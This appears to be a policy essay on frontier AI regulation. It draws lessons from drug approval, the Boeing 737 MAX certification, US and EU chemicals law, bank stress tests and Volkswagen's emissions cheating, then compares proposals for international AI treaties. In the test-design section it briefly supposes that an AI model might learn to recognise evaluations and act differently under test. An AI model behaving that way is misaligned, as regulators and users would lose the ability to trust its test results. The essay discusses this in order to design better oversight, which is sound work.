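Requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked exposed many ineffective ones, staged trials limited how many people took unproven drugs, and monitoring after approval caught many dangers that trials had missed. Frontier AI regulation has only parts of this system. No Western law requires a developer to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before release, and under the EU's Code of Practice the developer decides whether its own model is safe enough.

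Some developers voluntarily release models in stages, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Staged release is only partly like a drug trial, because the first users may be security experts with every reason to behave well, whereas the danger comes from other people. A drug trial tests patients similar to those who will later take the drug and measures the outcome that matters. AI testers usually have to rely on proxy tasks, and the developer may alter the model after testing.

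Monitoring could work better for closed AI models than for drugs, because the developer can see how people use them from the first day instead of waiting years for doctors' reports. It hardly works for open-weight models. Drug companies must also report serious harm during trials and review evidence as it accumulates throughout development, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. The nearest AI equivalent would be a duty to report what goes wrong during internal testing. California's incident rules cover only part of this.

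### How regulators certify an aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree on which safety requirements apply to a new design, then on how the company will show that it meets each one, by calculation, inspection or test. Engineers test individual parts, then larger structures on the ground, then the complete aircraft in flight. The FAA certifies the design when the company has dealt with every item in the plan. It approves the factory separately, and each aircraft built there needs its own certificate.

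This process finds problems earlier than a single test before release would, while engineers can still fix them cheaply. It also forces both sides to say in advance what would count as passing. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar process for AI, in which a regulator and a developer would draw up the release requirements while the model is still in training.

Flying has become extraordinarily safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 2024 how many passengers boarded commercial flights worldwide for each one killed:

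| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by a factor of about 39 after 1968, but certification does not explain all of the drop. The US government was already certifying aircraft designs in the late 1920s, so the existence of the system cannot account for the later improvement. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, simulators improved pilots' training, and new instruments warned crews about nearby aircraft and high ground. Airlines in different countries also have very different safety records even when they fly the same certified aircraft, which suggests that training, maintenance and air traffic control matter a great deal. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided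 near Washington, killing 67 people, and better certification of the airliner's design would probably not have saved them.

Accident investigation probably contributed more than certification to the steady improvement in aviation safety. Independent investigators work out why an aircraft crashed and publish the cause. The regulator can then order every airline to correct the fault and add a requirement for future designs. Certification makes manufacturers meet that requirement in new aircraft, so the two depend on each other, and nobody has cleanly measured their separate effects.

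### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

The 737 MAX is more direct evidence, because official investigators traced two crashes to particular failures in the certification process. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It sought approval for the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the review concentrated on what had changed.

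The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if it rose too steeply. In the original design, MCAS would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and move part of the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests had begun, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed a second condition for switching the software on, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

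The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

By then, the FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees who were authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing still paid and managed them. A House of Representatives committee investigation published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in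 about four seconds.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off its MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The second crash was also a failure of monitoring. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX for 20 months.

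For decades, the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees to act for it while accident rates fell, so delegation alone was not enough to cause the disaster. Some delegation is also unavoidable, because no regulator could repeat every test itself. Delegation became dangerous when FAA officials lost track of a late change and the employees acting for the agency had reason to fear their own employer. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA power to approve the individual employees who act for it.

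Frontier AI testing already has some of these weaknesses. Developers do most of their own testing and often change a model late, through more post-training or by connecting it to new tools. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can also avoid outside evaluation by showing that a model is as safe as one already assessed, which is similar to Boeing's argument. Officials could reduce the risk by requiring developers to record every change made after the main tests and to repeat any tests whose results the change might affect.

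Aircraft engineers can calculate the load at which a wing should break and then bend a real wing until it does, but nobody can calculate how a language model will behave in a new situation. AI also has no established independent body, as aviation does, to investigate serious incidents and publish the causes so that every developer can learn from them. Governments could create one before they work out how to certify a model, which is a harder problem.

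### American chemicals law and the burden of proof

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the government had to find evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could do much about it. Companies could go on selling the about 62,000 substances already on the market without any new review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test a substance, but usually only after first showing that it might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts.

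By the mid-2000s, the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of these substances and had restricted only five substances or groups of substances, according to the Government Accountability Office. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, it issued a broad ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk.

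The rule for new chemicals was stricter than the rule for old ones, but still lenient. A manufacturer had to give the EPA 90 days' notice and could then proceed unless the agency intervened. It had to submit any safety test results it already had but did not have to run new tests, and only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety data. Officials mostly estimated a new chemical's dangers from those of similar chemicals. They still secured some reduction in risk for about 3,500 of the first 32,000 new chemicals they reviewed, far more than they managed for old ones. New chemicals differ from old ones, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that officials can do much more when manufacturers must submit a product for review before it has customers and factories.

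Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA can order tests more easily, must work through existing chemicals in order of priority, and must decide whether each new chemical is safe before a company makes it. Officials consider costs when choosing a remedy, but not when judging whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. By the end of 2024, the agency had issued final restrictions on ten existing chemicals, about twice as many as in the forty years before 2016. Five were toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, which it restricted in January 2021. It restricted the other five, including the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, after full risk evaluations. But it has often missed the 90-day limit for reviewing new chemicals because Congress gave it more work without enough staff.

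### Europe's rule of no data, no market

The European Union moved the burden of proof to companies. Under its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more tests required for larger quantities. A company that doesn't supply the data may not sell the substance. The rule also covers substances that were already in use, which companies had to register by 2010, 2013 or 2018.

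| | US law of 1976 | US law since 2016 | EU's REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substances already on sale | About 62,000 stayed without review | EPA reviews them in order of priority | Companies had to register them by 2018 at the latest |
| Who must act first | EPA must show a possible risk to get tests | EPA must act, but can order tests more easily | Company must supply data |
| New substances | Allowed after 90 days unless EPA intervened | EPA must decide first | Company must register first |
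| Substances tested or registered | Fewer than 200 existing ones tested under EPA orders by the mid-2000s | First 10 priority reviews, with more under way | 21,551 registered by the 2018 deadline |
| Restrictions | 5 substances or groups by the mid-2000s | 10 existing substances by the end of 2024 | More than 70 entries on the restriction list; 59 on a list of substances that need special permission |

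The counts measure different things, because a registration may rely on old studies or on data from a similar chemical, and one entry on a restriction list can cover a whole group of chemicals. Even so, the gap between fewer than 200 and more than 21,000 is too large for differences in definition to explain. Europeans learned about far more substances because companies could not sell them without supplying data.

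The European Chemicals Agency checks only some chemical registrations in detail, and it has found important information missing from most of those it has checked. It tends to choose suspicious ones, so the others may be more complete. Companies had a strong incentive to submit a file by the deadline but less incentive to make it complete, because they could usually keep selling while the agency asked for missing information. A rule that only required AI developers to submit test results before release could easily have the same problem.

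It is also much harder to show that REACH made people healthier. Diseases linked to chemicals can take decades to appear, and people are exposed to many substances at once. European governments have restricted more chemicals than the EPA has, but they also had other environmental laws and different industries, so the difference may not be due to REACH. There is strong evidence that placing the burden of proof on companies produces information about chemicals, but the evidence that it prevents illness is mostly indirect.

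Rules for frontier AI mix the two systems. The EU requires developers to assess the riskiest models and submit a report, which resembles registration. A stop power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would make officials prove the danger themselves. Without the power to compel a developer to hand over the model and its test records, they would be in much the same position as the EPA after 1976.

The 1976 law made it easier to keep selling an untested chemical than to introduce a new one, even if the new one was safer. Strict rules for new AI models could likewise keep people on older models with weaker safeguards. The EU has at least set a deadline of August 2027 for developers of older models to comply.

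## How accurate official tests and predictions have been

An approval rule protects people only if the tests and forecasts behind it are roughly right. Researchers have compared official tests and forecasts with later events in three fields: the environmental effects of building projects, bank losses in a recession, and pollution from cars.

### Environmental forecasts

Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to describe the likely environmental effects of a major project before going ahead with it, and many other countries have copied the rule. These environmental impact statements resemble the risk reports AI developers now write, because in both cases the organisation making the forecasts usually wants the project to proceed.

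In the 1980s, American researchers followed up 29 such statements, for projects that included dams, roads, housing and nuclear plants. The statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave a figure, and only one gave a numerical probability. The researchers then compared 239 effects with what the statements had forecast:

- 65 (27 per cent) were close to the forecast.
- 64 (27 per cent) fitted the forecast mainly because it was so vague.
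- 15 (6 per cent) plainly contradicted it.
- The rest fell somewhere in between.

One statement forecast that local schools had enough room for the children from a new apartment complex. Enrolment could have fallen or nearly doubled without contradicting this forecast. A more definite forecast ruled out any chance that bullets from a police firing range would reach a new housing development, but in 1983 bullets fired by visiting military police hit several houses and gardens there. When forecasters got the size of an effect wrong, the true effect was smaller than forecast in 25 cases and larger in 10, but some of these effects were benefits that had justified the project.

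R. C. Buckley's 1991 Australian audit of 181 statements found more worrying errors, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. He used only predictions that were important, numerical and testable. Their average accuracy, meaning how close they came rather than how many were right, was 44 per cent. Accuracy averaged 53 per cent where the damage was no worse than predicted, but only 33 per cent where it was worse and people most needed a warning.

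*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects and judged 383 of them, or 44 per cent, accurate or nearly so. The auditors could not check another 377, mostly because the wording was vague, the data were missing or it was too early to tell. Of the 488 they could check, 79 per cent were accurate or nearly so.

Forecasters did much better at listing the kinds of effect a project would have. The British auditors found only six effects that nobody had predicted, and the American researchers found three. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a note from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, likewise finds that assessors rarely miss an effect but often get its size wrong. AI developers may not list effects as well. Engineers had built many dams and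 roads before anyone wrote these statements, whereas each new generation of AI models may do things no earlier model could.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

A stress test estimates how much a financial company would lose in a crisis and whether it has enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors do. In 1992, Congress told a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to design one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of American housing finance. OFHEO took almost a decade, and when the test came into force in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company able to pass it had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

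Both companies reported more than enough capital to pass the test in all 24 quarters it applied. In September 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, 2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business, to find out what had gone wrong.

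OFHEO had estimated default rates from data on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and never updated the estimates. In that data, people who borrowed more than 90 per cent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted, even when Frame and colleagues gave it the actual house prices.

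OFHEO's crisis scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11 per cent in the scenario but by almost 18 per cent in reality. In the scenario, prices first rose slightly for two and a half years, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default.

Frame and colleagues updated the model every quarter and added information such as credit scores and local unemployment. They then calculated when expected losses on these mortgages would have exceeded the legal minimum capital for them:

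| Model | With OFHEO's house-price scenario | With the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with more information | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

Updating the model would have given the regulator most of a year's extra warning. The earliest date in the table depends on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues accept that a test can be sound even if its scenario is milder than the eventual crisis, since a test severe enough to cover any crisis might cost more than it saved.

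Even the improved version would have found the companies sound for most of the period, because the test covered only mortgages they already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 against including future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative. An AI assessment has the same weakness if it covers only the current model and ignores the tools and further training that people will add.

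The rules OFHEO worked under made its test hard to improve. The law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test and to publish enough detail for anyone with the data to reproduce the results. OFHEO therefore published every equation and figure, and would have needed to follow a cumbersome procedure to make any major change. The two companies also had considerable influence in Congress, which set OFHEO's budget each year. Frame and colleagues suspect that OFHEO's staff were reluctant to make changes that might hurt the companies. They also think that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have let the companies take risks the model measured badly.

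### The 2009 bank tests

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against new scenarios written for the purpose. The Treasury promised capital to any bank that needed more and could not raise it privately. According to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), ten banks needed more capital. Nine raised it from investors, and the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, got it from the Treasury.

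Regulators published their methods and each bank's results, which helped restore confidence. The promise of public money was an important reason they could do this safely. If investors had learned that a bank was short of capital and had nowhere to get it, they might have rushed to withdraw their money. AI officials would similarly find it easier to publish a bad result if they already had a remedy, such as a plan to give defenders early access to a dangerous model.

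The test succeeded as a rescue, but it is harder to say how accurate it was. GAO halved the predicted two-year losses for the harsher scenario and compared them with the banks' losses in 2009:

| Type of loan | Half of the predicted two-year loss | Actual loss in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 1.9% |
| Commercial property | 4.5–6% | 2.3% |
| Business loans | 2.5–4% | 2.5% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 10.1% |

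Most losses were at or below the predicted range, but OCC (2010), a speech from the office that supervises national banks, points out that the economy had also done far better than the harsher scenario assumed. Low losses in a milder recession do not show that the predictions were right for a severe one. Credit-card losses were slightly above the range despite the milder conditions, so that prediction may have been too low. All these comparisons are rough because losses are rarely spread evenly over two years.

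### Whether to publish the test

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, now tests large banks regularly and uses the results to set how much capital they need. On September 30, 2026, its board voted 6–1 to invite public comment each year on the scenarios and on major model changes, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Starting in 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. In December 2024, industry groups had sued for more openness, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, from a Chinese financial news service.

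Michael Barr cast the only vote against. When the board first proposed changes, Barr (2025) had warned in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* of "a sequel" to OFHEO's mistakes. He expected banks to buy assets whose risks the published models understated. He also expected them to complain only about errors that raised their capital requirements, so each round of comments would make the test easier.

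Supporters of disclosure also have a reasonable case. Miran (2025) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the Federal Reserve's test had always been obscure and had never been rigorously checked, as it would be if published. A secret test can contain mistakes that outsiders would have found quickly, and a company that fails it has little chance to show that the testers were wrong.

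OFHEO's failure supports Barr's concern about slow revision more strongly than his concern about gaming, because Frame and colleagues measured the harm from the outdated model but only inferred that disclosure encouraged the companies to take risks the model missed. The 2009 regulators published much about their methods, though some participants complained that they had not explained how certain assumptions led to the results. Regulators can therefore be open about how they test without committing to a fixed formula that companies can run themselves.

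### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could distinguish an official emissions test from ordinary driving. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the EPA, the software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. There, emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, reached up to 40 times the legal limit.

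Researchers exposed this without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesel cars sold in America to be cleaner than European ones because American limits were stricter, and it paid a team at West Virginia University to check. In 2013, the team put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and a Volkswagen Passat at 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit when tested in a California government laboratory.

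The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so it was hard to blame the Volkswagen results on the road test being harsher than the laboratory test.

The team's road results, published in May 2014, raised the alarm, but Volkswagen did not admit to the software until September 2015. In the meantime, it blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update. California's regulator then repeated one part of the laboratory test over and over and found that an updated car's emissions kept rising. Volkswagen confessed only after regulators refused to approve its next model year's diesels for sale.

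Regulators had already had a warning in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled American charges that their software allowed more pollution on the motorway than in the official test. The EPA later introduced road testing for trucks but still tested cars mainly in the laboratory.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told car manufacturers that it would add new tests and would not reveal what they were. The European Union has required new types of car to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test since September 2017. On the road, a diesel could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU reduced this to 1.43 times, or about 114 milligrams, for new types from 2020.

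Diesel cars approved under the road test have been much cleaner in use than those approved a few years earlier. The test is probably not the only reason, because manufacturers also had better technology by then and faced intense public scrutiny. The test covers only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a car may still pollute more outside that range.

### Designing tests for AI models

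Developers should make forecasts that somebody can later prove wrong. A promise that a model's safeguards are "robust" is as hard to check as the forecast about school places. A developer could instead predict that, in the first six months after release, no more than 1 in 100,000 harmful requests will get past the safeguards. If users made 2 million such requests, the forecast would allow 20 failures, and an outside reviewer who found 80 would know that the failure rate was at least four times the predicted maximum. The comparison with environmental forecasts is weak here because people who misuse AI change their methods when a safeguard blocks them, and a river does not adapt in this way. Reviewers will also miss some failures.

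Testers should keep the current questions private and change the tasks, the order and the setting. They can still publish what they measure, how they score it and the questions they have retired, and let vetted outsiders check the current questions for mistakes. They can also compare scores on old public questions with scores on new private ones of equal difficulty. If a model gets 90 per cent of the public questions right and 70 per cent of the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public questions or very similar ones.

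Varying the test may work less well for AI than it did for cars. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, from clues that testers have not noticed, and there may be no separate piece of software to find.

Tests also need an expiry date. A law could make each one lapse after a year unless officials had reviewed its assumptions about attackers' skills, available tools and the best ways to draw out a model's abilities. Officials would need to be able to update these assumptions within weeks, without the sort of procedure that discouraged OFHEO from doing so. They should keep a few private tasks unchanged so they can still compare one year's models with the next. But updating the assumptions will help less than it would have helped OFHEO, which could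 have used years of data on mortgage defaults. Nobody has similar data on AI catastrophes, so the new assumptions may be no more accurate than the old ones.

Finally, officials should monitor how models behave in real use, as drug regulators do by tracking side effects after approval. For a closed model, an independent reviewer could examine a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and compare the model's conduct with its conduct in tests. The West Virginia team could rent or borrow a car and test it without Volkswagen's help, but an AI reviewer would depend on the developer for the records. The law would therefore have to give the reviewer access and let the reviewer choose the sample. The sample would still miss some of the most serious misuse, because a person who gets dangerous advice from a model may act on it months later and somewhere else.

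## Designing an international agreement on AI

A country can enforce its rules only on developers it can control, so a government that blocks a dangerous model at home may soon face a similar one from abroad. States can reduce this problem by making binding commitments to one another. They have already made several agreements on AI, but none limits how capable a frontier model may be or how much computing power a developer may use to train it.

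### What states have agreed so far

The main binding agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It binds only the signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect about three months after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members.

Even for the states that join it, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI does little about the dangers that testers look for before release. Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that it makes exceptions for private companies, national security, defence and work done before deployment. A state that did not help negotiate the convention can join only if every existing party consents, so it is unlikely to lead to a treaty that includes China.

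The other arrangements are voluntary. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. National AI institutes formed a network in November 2024 to compare their testing methods, but China was not among its ten founding members. By then, the American and British institutes had begun jointly testing models, including OpenAI's o1.

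The newest arrangement is between the US and China. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States a few days later. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Urgent* (2026) that the two governments agreed during the visit to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

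Public reports in November left it unclear whether the US-China AI talks had begun. On November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

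It is also unclear which incidents would count. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, hurt nobody. American officials might reasonably think China had no need to know about it, while Chinese officials might want to know that an American company had lost control of its models. A written list of reportable events, with a deadline for the first warning, would settle most such cases without limiting either country's AI.

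### Four designs for a stronger agreement

Researchers have proposed many treaties that would go further. Four of them show how much the designs differ:

- Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention, in which states agree on broad aims and a way to keep negotiating, then add detailed duties in later treaties called protocols.
- Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty. Developers could train a model above a compute threshold only while public institutes were satisfied that its risks were acceptable.
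- Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, not companies, for how well they oversee AI.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a full draft treaty that bans large training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction.

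| | Framework convention | Conditional treaty | Certification of countries | Ban on large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | A few agreed dangers at first, more through protocols | Training above a threshold, unless audits go well | Whatever the organisation's standards cover | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence |
| Who must join | As many states as possible | At least the US and China | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | The US and China first, then nearly everyone |
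| What members gain | Safety, market access and a share of AI's benefits | Safety, perhaps with trade and shared benefits | Safety and trade with other members | Safety and the right to own AI chips in quantity |
| Who updates it | The members, at regular conferences | National AI institutes, for the threshold | The organisation, for its standards | The US and China |

### What to limit

Most of these proposals base their thresholds on training compute, but Scholefield and colleagues found that the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

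Scher and colleagues set two main thresholds. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only approved techniques. Both models in the earlier example of compute triggers would be illegal.

A separate limit on chips supports these thresholds. Members would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

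10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the ban.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call unfortunate but necessary. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP using only 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is close to the lower threshold. If research continued, officials would have to keep lowering the thresholds until they were monitoring ordinary computers. However, it is much harder for officials to tell whether a mathematician is doing banned research than to count chips.

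Models trained before the treaty would remain in use, but developers could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues say states need to stop before anyone trains a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, because otherwise they would also have to control its use. They published the draft in November 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos models appeared. A treaty negotiated now would probably need rules on who may run such models and how their owners protect the weights.

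Scholefield and colleagues propose a more permissive agreement. Institutes would use the compute threshold only to choose which models to examine. They would test each of these models at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings, and member states would have to pause work on any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would cover military projects as well as companies.

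This design depends heavily on the institutes trusting one another. Each may get deep access only to models built in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. A government that tests its own leading company's models has an interest in a good result. Foreign testers could observe the most important tests, but they might learn secrets about the model.

Villalobos and Maas propose a convention that would let states postpone the hardest of these decisions. It would immediately ban the few things most governments already consider unacceptable and leave other limits to later protocols. This approach suits a technology whose dangers are still uncertain, but the first treaty might leave out the limits that matter most.

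### Who must join, and when rivals would sign

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. A treaty that limits frontier models therefore needs both countries from the start and nearly all others soon afterwards.

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to limit their frontier AI or to race. Getting ahead is worth 4 points and falling behind costs 4. If both race, neither gets ahead. If either one races, both also face an expected loss from an AI catastrophe, which could be small (1 point) or large (6 points). The numbers are invented, and A's score comes first:

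| | Small loss: B limits | Small loss: B races | Large loss: B limits | Large loss: B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limits | 0, 0 | −5, 3 | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| A races | 3, −5 | −1, −1 | −2, −10 | −6, −6 |

If the expected loss is small, A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and end up with −1, although both would prefer 0. They might sign a treaty, but each would gain 3 points by cheating. If inspectors caught 60 per cent of cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 5 points (3 ÷ 0.6) to deter it.

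If the expected loss is large, neither country gains by cheating on a partner that keeps its word. But A would still rather race than be the only one to hold back. If *p* is the chance that B complies, A should limit its AI when:

−10(1 − *p*) > −2*p* − 6(1 − *p*), so *p* > 2/3

A treaty between frightened rivals needs good inspections more than harsh penalties, because each side mainly has to be convinced that the other is complying.

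A country that is sure to win the race is harder to persuade to sign. Suppose A would get ahead even if both countries raced. If the loss were small, racing would give A 3 points, so it would want at least 3 points in compensation for signing. If the loss were large, racing would give it −2, and it would sign without compensation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which would make the United States the more likely of the two to refuse.

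All of this depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. The September agreement is only weak evidence that this has changed, because it requires neither country to give anything up.

### When the treaty takes effect

A treaty's entry-into-force clause can protect a cautious country from having to limit its AI alone, because the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it. Drafters can define "enough" in several ways. The Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications, so it can take effect quickly, but it could do so without any of the countries that build frontier models. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify, and it has still not taken effect.

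To take effect, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on shares of computing power. Suppose country A has 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, country B has 20 per cent and all other countries together have 20 per cent. The treaty could take effect without B if the threshold were 75 per cent, but it would need both A and B if the threshold were above 80 per cent.

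Requiring both the US and China to ratify a treaty on frontier AI before it enters into force would give each a veto. But the treaty could achieve little without either country, so the veto is less of a drawback than it would be in most treaties. Scholefield and colleagues regard both countries as essential but propose no entry-into-force clause. A clause that requires ratification by states with a high share of computing power, or one that names the two countries, would fit their design.

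### What members gain

A country may not join an agreement for safety alone, since it can get much of the safety benefit of others' restraint without limiting itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes a commercial incentive as well: certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified ones. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares this to how international bodies oversee aviation and shipping.

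Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. A trade penalty could also make joining the better choice for a country that expects to win the race, if exclusion from foreign markets would lose it more than the 3 points it would gain by racing.

An import ban would be hard to apply to everything that contains AI. A car maker may use an AI model to write some of its software, and a customs officer cannot see this by inspecting the car. The ban would probably work better for AI services and for products whose makers already have to document their suppliers. It would also hardly affect a country's military AI, which the proposal leaves out.

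Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Villalobos and Maas would also offer members a share of AI's benefits, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime offers access to civilian technology. Giving members access that a model's developer can monitor would be safer than giving them a copy of the model's weights.

### Keeping the terms up to date

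An AI treaty would become outdated unless members could change its technical terms quickly. Framework conventions, which leave details to later protocols, have a mixed record on speed. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it, but the Montreal Protocol took effect four months after its parent convention. Countries often choose a framework convention because they cannot agree on details, so the later negotiations are likely to be hard.

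Villalobos and Maas would reduce the delay by listing the protocols in the original treaty, perhaps with deadlines for negotiating them, and by starting compliance checks immediately. Deadlines would put pressure on governments but could not make them agree.

The draft by Scher and colleagues could change much faster. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of its technical body could immediately change a compute threshold. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council, initially just the US and China, approved it. The Council could also amend the treaty itself by consensus, while other members could only make recommendations.

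Other countries may refuse to join on those terms. Villalobos and Maas note that India stayed out of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention partly because it had not helped to negotiate it. As a compromise, the technical body could adjust numerical limits quickly, but new kinds of restriction would require a wider vote. A country could then accept a changing compute threshold without giving the US and China the power to rewrite its other duties.

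### How an agreement ends

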